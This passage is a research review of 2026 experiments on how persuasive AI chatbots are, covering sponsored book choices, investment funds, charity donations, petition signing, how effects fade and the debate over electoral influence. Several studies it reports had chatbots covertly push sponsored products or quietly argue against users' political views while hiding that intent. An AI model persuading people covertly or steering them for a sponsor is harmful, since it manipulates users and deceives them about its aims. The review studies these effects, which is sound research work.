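Most of the effects so far were measured with ratings that paid participants gave within minutes of a conversation. Shops, charities and campaigns care more about what people do and what they still think months later. A persuader that learns from replies has only people's written words to use, and these may be a poor guide to their actions or later opinions.

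### Choosing a book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, expecting to receive it. The software secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored" and promoted them in one of five ways.

| Condition | How the software promoted sponsored books | People who chose one |
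|---|---|---|
| Search placement | Top of each page of search results | 22.4% |
| Chat placement | First in a chatbot's list, with a neutral description | 26.8% |
| Chat persuasion | Same list, but the chatbot had to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% |
| Labelled persuasion | The same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% |
| Covert persuasion | The chatbot also had to hide its intent | 40.7% |

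Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Replacing the search page with a chatbot raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 4.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points, while telling the chatbot to persuade raised it by 34.4 points. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models' persuasiveness matters far more than the conversational format.

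This is convincing for a neutral conversation. People in the chat placement group described their tastes to a helpful chatbot, and that alone did little for the sponsor. But no group saw persuasive descriptions on a search page, so the experiment can't show whether persuasion works better in conversation than on a page.

The two methods that best predicted a sponsored choice were adding caveats to the books that weren't sponsored and describing those books flatly. Neither requires a person's replies, since a static page could do both. The third-best predictor was tailoring the pitch to the reader, which could depend on replies. However, the models chose their own methods, so they may have used some of them more often with customers who were easily persuaded.

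It is also easier to persuade people to choose an unfamiliar novel than to change their political position. When Salvi and colleagues offered people a dollar in place of the book they had chosen, more than 60% in every condition took the dollar. People the chatbot had persuaded were no more likely to take it than the others, so they seem to have liked their choices about as much as the others did, but few people in any group liked their choices very much.

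The chatbot's goal also affected people's choices in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), where they chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was clearly better. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by over 20 points, while one promoting the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30 points. Presenting the chatbot as a bank's, with a disclosed interest in the choice, did not weaken its influence.

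### Giving money and signing petitions

The last experiment in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. After a text conversation, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1).

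Canvassers from this firm had typically held about 10,000 conversations, so they were well practised at reading people. They could also see every reply, yet they raised less than a third as much as the AI. But they normally work face to face, and typing may have hidden much of their skill. The AI had instructions to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. No participants read those facts on a static page for comparison, so it is unclear how much the conversation itself contributed.

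Facts worked less well for another kind of action, signing petitions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 UK adults and eight real petitions. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. Conversations with an AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

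The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and prompt, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, and across eight persuasion strategies it was 0.18. With 15 data points, though, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight the range is wider. The eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, which makes any correlation hard to detect.

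In the first experiment, the information strategy raised support for the petitions by 0.20 standardized units, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but it produced no more signatures. In the second, it was again among the best strategies for changing attitudes but came last for signing, at 16.2 points.

These comparisons are between versions of the AI, not between people, so someone who comes to agree may still be more likely to sign. But Hackenburg and colleagues also found that attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who already had. Suppose the chatbot asks Maya to sign a petition for the road charge. She might write "you've convinced me about the exemptions" and still not sign, while a neighbour who always liked the charge might answer "yes, I know" to every message and then sign.

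Agreement in a reply is therefore a poor predictor of whether a person will act. A persuader that took it as a sign of success might keep giving Maya's neighbour facts when a simple request would be more effective. A question about where to sign would be a better signal, but it may come only at the end of the conversation, when the persuader has little chance to adapt.

One result does favour adaptation. The most effective strategy for signing, at 23.7 points, was a "mega" prompt that let the model choose among all the other strategies during the conversation. But the runner-up, which helped people plan when and how to act, was close behind at 21.2 points. People's ratings also suggest that the mega model used most of the techniques at once, so its small lead could equally come from variety or from choosing techniques well. In the 2025 study, a similar prompt had changed attitudes less than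 the information prompt did.

People's actions can change even when their beliefs hardly do. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) studied about 4,000 Americans and gave some of them up to five minutes to discuss inflation and their finances with an AI assistant. The assistant generally recommended spending less. Its advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but their explanations of inflation and their grasp of economic concepts stayed much the same.

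### What remains after months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone from their four experiments to a new survey. 2,782 people from the three attitude experiments rated their views again, in most cases about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to detect. People from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

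Much of the persuasive effect may fade early. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. The 2024 conversations about conspiracy theories had lost almost none of their effect after two months. Someone who learns that the evidence for a conspiracy theory is false may have little reason to return to it, whereas people hear new political arguments every week.

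Conversation doesn't seem to make persuasion last longer. In the tuition experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot and the video lost nearly the same share of their effects over five weeks. If the chatbot had found and answered people's real objections, its effect might have faded more slowly than the video's.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest testing whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect. Several conversations would also give a persuader far more replies to learn from than a single ten-minute chat.

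### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested repeated persuasion with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used the unmodified chatbot, and a third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

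Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

Perhaps the chatbot had many chances to adapt but gained little from them. Over eight weeks, people tell a chatbot more about their work, money and families than they would in a survey response. If knowing about a person made an AI much more persuasive, even a few well-chosen remarks should have had some effect. The small gain from personalization in the 2025 UK study fits this interpretation.

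The other possible explanation is that the policy rarely came up. If only the people who raised it could be influenced, the effect on them would be 0.034 divided by their share of the group. That would be 0.068 if half the group raised it, and 0.34, almost as much as in the open conversation, if a tenth did. The average effect is compatible with either figure, so we can't tell how strongly those people were influenced without knowing how often the policy came up.

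Other evidence suggests that political questions are a small part of what people ask chatbots. In a September 2026 survey cited in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), 11% of registered voters reported using chatbots for election information. A single economic policy is a much narrower subject, though it could also come up in a question about prices or wages.

Memory between conversations also matters. Maya might ask a chatbot for the cheapest way to drive to the hospital, and it could mention that the road charge exempts her trips. If she returned to the subject three weeks later, a chatbot without memory would no longer have any information about her father. Each of her many short conversations would begin without information from the earlier ones, so in-context adaptation could not build up over the eight weeks.

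Secrecy probably also weakened the persuasion. In the book experiment, chat persuasion raised sponsored choices by 34.4 points over chat placement, but covert persuasion raised them by only about 14, a loss of roughly 60%. If the same loss applied to the open conversation's 0.36, about 0.14 would remain, which is still four times the effect Kalla found. This is only a rough guide, since books and policies may differ. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect probably had less time to fade.

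A chatbot also gets poor feedback when people don't realize it is trying to persuade them. They have no reason to object, so their replies reveal little about what keeps them from agreeing.

A shortage of relevant exchanges therefore seems the more likely explanation, and the experiment is only a weak test of adaptation. To test it properly, researchers would need to count those exchanges and give memory to a random half of the chatbots. But whatever its cause, the small effect is evidence of how much chatbots influence people in ordinary use. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

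### The dispute over real-world influence

An economist's argument for scepticism is that if AI persuasion worked outside experiments, its results should be visible by now. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looks for them in the 2026 US midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that 1.7% of them replied, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Tadepalli also notes that none of the covert influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject gained a real audience.

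Tadepalli's explanation is that persuaders normally have to win people's attention, whereas participants in experiments have already agreed to read long messages and tend to trust the chatbot. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that the effects in experiments are real but also considers getting attention the harder problem.

Election results are the weakest evidence in this case. An AI-generated advertisement is usually a static message, so we can learn little about conversation from its failure. Many things can also shift an election or a poll by four points. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, campaigns used AI texting to hear from voters and only sometimes to persuade them.

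The reply rate is much stronger evidence. Suppose that everyone who replied moved by 12.9 points, the AI's immediate effect in the follow-up sample of the 2026 study. The average across all the voters who received a text would then be

$$0.017 \times 12.9 \approx 0.2 \text{ points}$$

Using replies better would not increase a chatbot's effect on the 98% of people who never send one. Doubling its effect on the people who do reply would add another 0.2 points, as would raising the reply rate from 1.7% to 3.4%.

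The same calculation shows why a real effect could go unnoticed. By the earlier sample-size formula, with the same 20-point spread, detecting a difference of 0.2 points would take more than 150,000 people per group, far more than an ordinary poll includes. So the lack of a visible swing doesn't rule out that chatbots persuade the few people who talk to them.

Those who take the risk seriously can also argue that persuasion doesn't need to reach everyone to be worth buying. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that a chatbot costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The chatbots in that research were only about as persuasive as advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found in survey experiments that newer models were more persuasive than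 campaign advertisements. This would lower the cost per persuaded voter further if the rest of the estimate holds.

Their best argument is that attention is scarce only when the persuader has to start the conversation, and shoppers come to the chatbot themselves. Salvi and colleagues cite figures that 30% to 45% of US consumers already use generative AI to research and compare products. A company that runs such a chatbot doesn't have to contend with a 1.7% reply rate. In the book experiment, only 22% of people in the chat persuasion group noticed any bias. This argument may not extend to politics, because the users in Kalla's study also came to the chatbot willingly and their views barely moved.

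In a real campaign, opponents would also have good reason to warn people that an AI persuader is biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT for three rounds. A short warning that the model was biased against their party reduced persuasion by 28%, even though people who saw it argued back more and so gave the model more objections to learn from.
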